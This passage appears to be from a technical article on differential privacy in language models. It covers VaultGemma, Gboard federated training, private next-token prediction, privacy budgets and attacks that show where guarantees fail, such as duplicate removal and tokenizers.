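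In a cleaner comparison, they fine-tuned the same model, GPT-J, on new Wikipedia articles with and without differential privacy. On AI topics, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct without privacy and 31.6% with ε = 8, slightly below the 32.9% before fine-tuning. The private model invented details where it had failed to learn them, rather than leaving them out, perhaps because the noise spread its probabilities over more possible tokens.

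They also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At ε = 30, it learned a fact only if the fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none. These thresholds apply to a small dataset. VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2 because its very large batches make the noise much smaller relative to the signal.

Google's follow-up work in 2026 focuses on other uses rather than a larger VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) describes private fine-tuning of Gemma models with the same software. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so the model can still output text it memorized before fine-tuning.

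Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe models of up to 10 million parameters for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Here the protected unit is everything that one device contributes. They state the guarantee in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a variant whose parameter ρ limits how far the results with and without a device's data can diverge. A standard inequality converts ρ into a limit on membership inference at even odds:

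V ≤ 1/2 + √(ρ/2) / 2

The best new English model has ρ = 0.215, which limits the attacker to 66.4%, compared with ρ = 0.641 and a limit of 78.3% for the model it was tested against. In a trial with 3.5 million devices per group, typing speed and the rate at which users corrected suggestions stayed about the same.

Much of the improvement came from scheduling. The new system collects encrypted data from all the devices before training starts, so it can spread their contributions evenly. In one comparison over 5,000 training rounds, a device contributed at most three times with the new system and eight with the old. For the same privacy budget, the old system would have needed almost twice as much noise.

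### Text repeated across records

VaultGemma's guarantee treats two copies of the same sequence as two separate records, so a training set that contains k copies of a text differs by k records from one that contains none. Removing one copy can change the probability of a result by a factor of e^ε, and removing all k can change it by a factor of e^(kε). The effective ε is therefore k times as large, and δ grows too.

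The table applies this to ε = 2, using the phone number from the earlier example, which now appears in several training sequences. The figures omit δ, which is too small to affect them.

| Sequences containing the text | Limit on guessing membership | Limit on guessing four digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.55% |
| 3 | 99.75% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 29.8% |
| 7 | over 99.9999% | none |

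Seven copies is realistic because Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. A phone number may also appear on many web pages. These figures are upper limits, so they don't mean that VaultGemma reveals such text.

The copies need not be exact. Saeidian and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which one patient's data in a medical database is perfectly correlated with that of many others. Differential privacy limits only what the patient's own record adds, and removing that record does little to hide the information because the other records still reveal it.

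Protecting each user rather than each record solves part of the problem. If a company can tell which records belong to the same user, it can clip that user's total contribution, so that repeating a text doesn't weaken the user's protection. Sinha and McKenna recommend this where data maps clearly to users. Web pages usually don't map clearly to users, and even user-level protection doesn't cover information that many users share.

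### Adding privacy to each answer

A company can instead leave its models' training unchanged and make each answer differentially private, which researchers call private prediction. This suits services that keep their weights secret, because it doesn't protect the weights. DP-SGD's guarantee covers an attacker who sees every training update, but a chatbot's users see only its answers.

Private prediction usually adds noise to an answer, but a language model already samples tokens at random. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) introduces PMixED, which uses this randomness. PMixED divides the private text into separate parts and fine-tunes one model on each. For every token, it mixes each model's probabilities with those of a public model, keeping the mixture within a set distance of the public probabilities. It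 then averages the mixtures and samples the token from that average. Removing one part of the private text can therefore change the probabilities only slightly.

Each answer uses up some of a privacy budget, so the guarantee weakens with every answer. If one answer is ε₁-differentially private, and the next is ε₂-differentially private whatever the first one was, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. The rule therefore allows for adaptive querying. The exponents add because the probabilities multiply, and limits on maximal leakage add in much the same way.

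Adding up ε values often overstates the privacy loss. Suppose a service gives 100 answers, each with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. The total ε is 10, which would allow an attacker to guess correctly up to 99.995% of the time. But each answer also has a ρ of at most ε²/2, or 0.005, and ρ adds up over adaptive queries too. The total ρ is therefore at most 0.5, which limits the attacker to guessing correctly 75% of the time.

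A service may also want to choose how much privacy loss to allow for the next answer after seeing the earlier ones. A privacy filter makes this possible by refusing any answer that would take the total loss over a fixed limit. A privacy odometer sets no limit in advance but keeps a running upper bound on the loss so far. If the loss allowed for each answer depends only on the queries and past answers, a user can predict when the filter will refuse, so the refusal reveals nothing about the data, as with a simulatable auditor.

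Privacy budgets run out quickly because a written answer contains many tokens, and each is a separate release. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that a longer series of tokens leaves less budget for each one, so such a system has to rely more on its public model. PMixED's operators also have to fix the number of predictions in advance. With a budget for about 100,000 tokens, PMixED performed no better than the public model alone.

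*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) reduces the privacy loss by calculating how much each prediction would actually change if one of the private models were missing. On Wikipedia articles, the system made 99,840 predictions at ε = 5.248 and δ = 10^−5. Its perplexity was 29.99, better than the 32.53 of a model trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8. But each prediction is a single token, so 99,840 predictions amount to only about 200 answers of 500 tokens, shared among all users.

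The 5.248 is also a weaker kind of guarantee, because it depends on the private data. Flemings and colleagues warn that publishing this figure or checking it against a preset budget leaks information. For example, stopping the service when the total reached 6 would reveal something about the data.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) describes a tracker that can deduct the actual privacy loss of each answer from the privacy budget when the system's guarantees allow it. If the total budget is 10 and the privacy loss per answer is at most 1 but averages 0.2, a tracker that deducts the maximum stops after 10 answers. Deducting the actual loss allows at least 50 answers on average.

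Another way to save privacy budget is to deduct it only for the records that contribute to an answer. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a system that looks up documents when a user asks a question. Its method, MuRAG, gives each document its own budget. A question reduces the budget only of documents whose relevance exceeds a fixed threshold, and the system stops using a document when its budget runs out.

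MuRAG answered 100 questions at a total ε of 10 and usually did better than the same model without the documents. Counting every question against every document would have required an ε of about 1,000. In a test on conversations between patients and doctors, a membership attack that asked 30 questions about each document had an AUC of about 0.6 without protection and 0.5 with it. An ε of 10 would permit a much more successful attack, so this result shows only that MuRAG stopped this particular attack.

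In the main tests, each document could contribute to only one question. If someone asked the same question again, the best documents were no longer available. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing the earlier answer, which adds no privacy loss because it is post-processing.

| System | What it protects | Privacy loss | How many answers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | One 1,024-token training sequence | ε ≤ 2 | Unlimited |
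| New Gboard English model | One device's contributions | ρ = 0.215 | Unlimited |
| Flemings and colleagues' adaptive system | One part of the fine-tuning text | ε = 5.248, dependent on the data | 99,840 tokens |
| MuRAG | One document in the lookup collection | ε = 10 | Unlimited, but documents drop out after use |

### Steps outside the private algorithm

A differential privacy guarantee covers only the steps included in its analysis. Debenedetti and colleagues showed how much this matters by removing near-duplicates from a set of small photographs before training an image classifier with DP-SGD.

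The attacker chose a target photograph and added 256 altered copies with the wrong label to the collected data. Each copy was similar enough to the target to count as its duplicate, but the copies differed enough not to count as duplicates of one another. Duplicate removal therefore deleted the copies only if the target was also in the data. Otherwise the copies stayed, and the attacker could detect their effect on the classifier.

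One photograph could change 256 training examples, but DP-SGD added only enough noise to hide a change to one example. The researchers trained 128 models with δ = 10^−5 and used the attack's success to estimate a lower bound on the true ε.

| ε according to the analysis of training alone | Estimated ε of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

At even prior odds, an ε of 1 limits the attacker to guessing correctly 73.1% of the time, while an ε of 7.5 allows up to 99.9%. Error counts from 128 models can't establish ε values this large on their own, so the exact figures must depend partly on a statistical model of the attack. But the reason for the failure is clear from the design and doesn't depend on those figures.

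DP-SGD worked correctly in this experiment, but its guarantee applied only to the data left after duplicate removal. The people in the collected data needed a guarantee that covered both duplicate removal and training, which a developer can provide by analyzing the two steps together. A filter that checks each record independently is safer than duplicate removal because adding one record can't cause it to delete others.

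VaultGemma's guarantee also applies only after Google has sampled documents and packed them into sequences. If adding one document shifts the boundaries of later sequences, it changes more than one protected unit.

The guarantee doesn't cover VaultGemma's tokenizer either. A tokenizer divides text into tokens using a vocabulary that its developers build from a large collection of text, and Google built this one without differential privacy. Such vocabularies can reveal unusual strings that appeared often in the text. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains several Reddit usernames. Debenedetti and colleagues show how to recover a hidden vocabulary just by querying the model.

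An output filter that consults the training data breaks the privacy guarantee, however private the weights are. Recovering from a crash during training can also leak information. If a Gboard training run stopped and repeated a round whose result it had already released, an observer would see two results with different noise and could learn more than the privacy budget allows. Daly and colleagues' system prevents this by restarting only from a point after the last released result.
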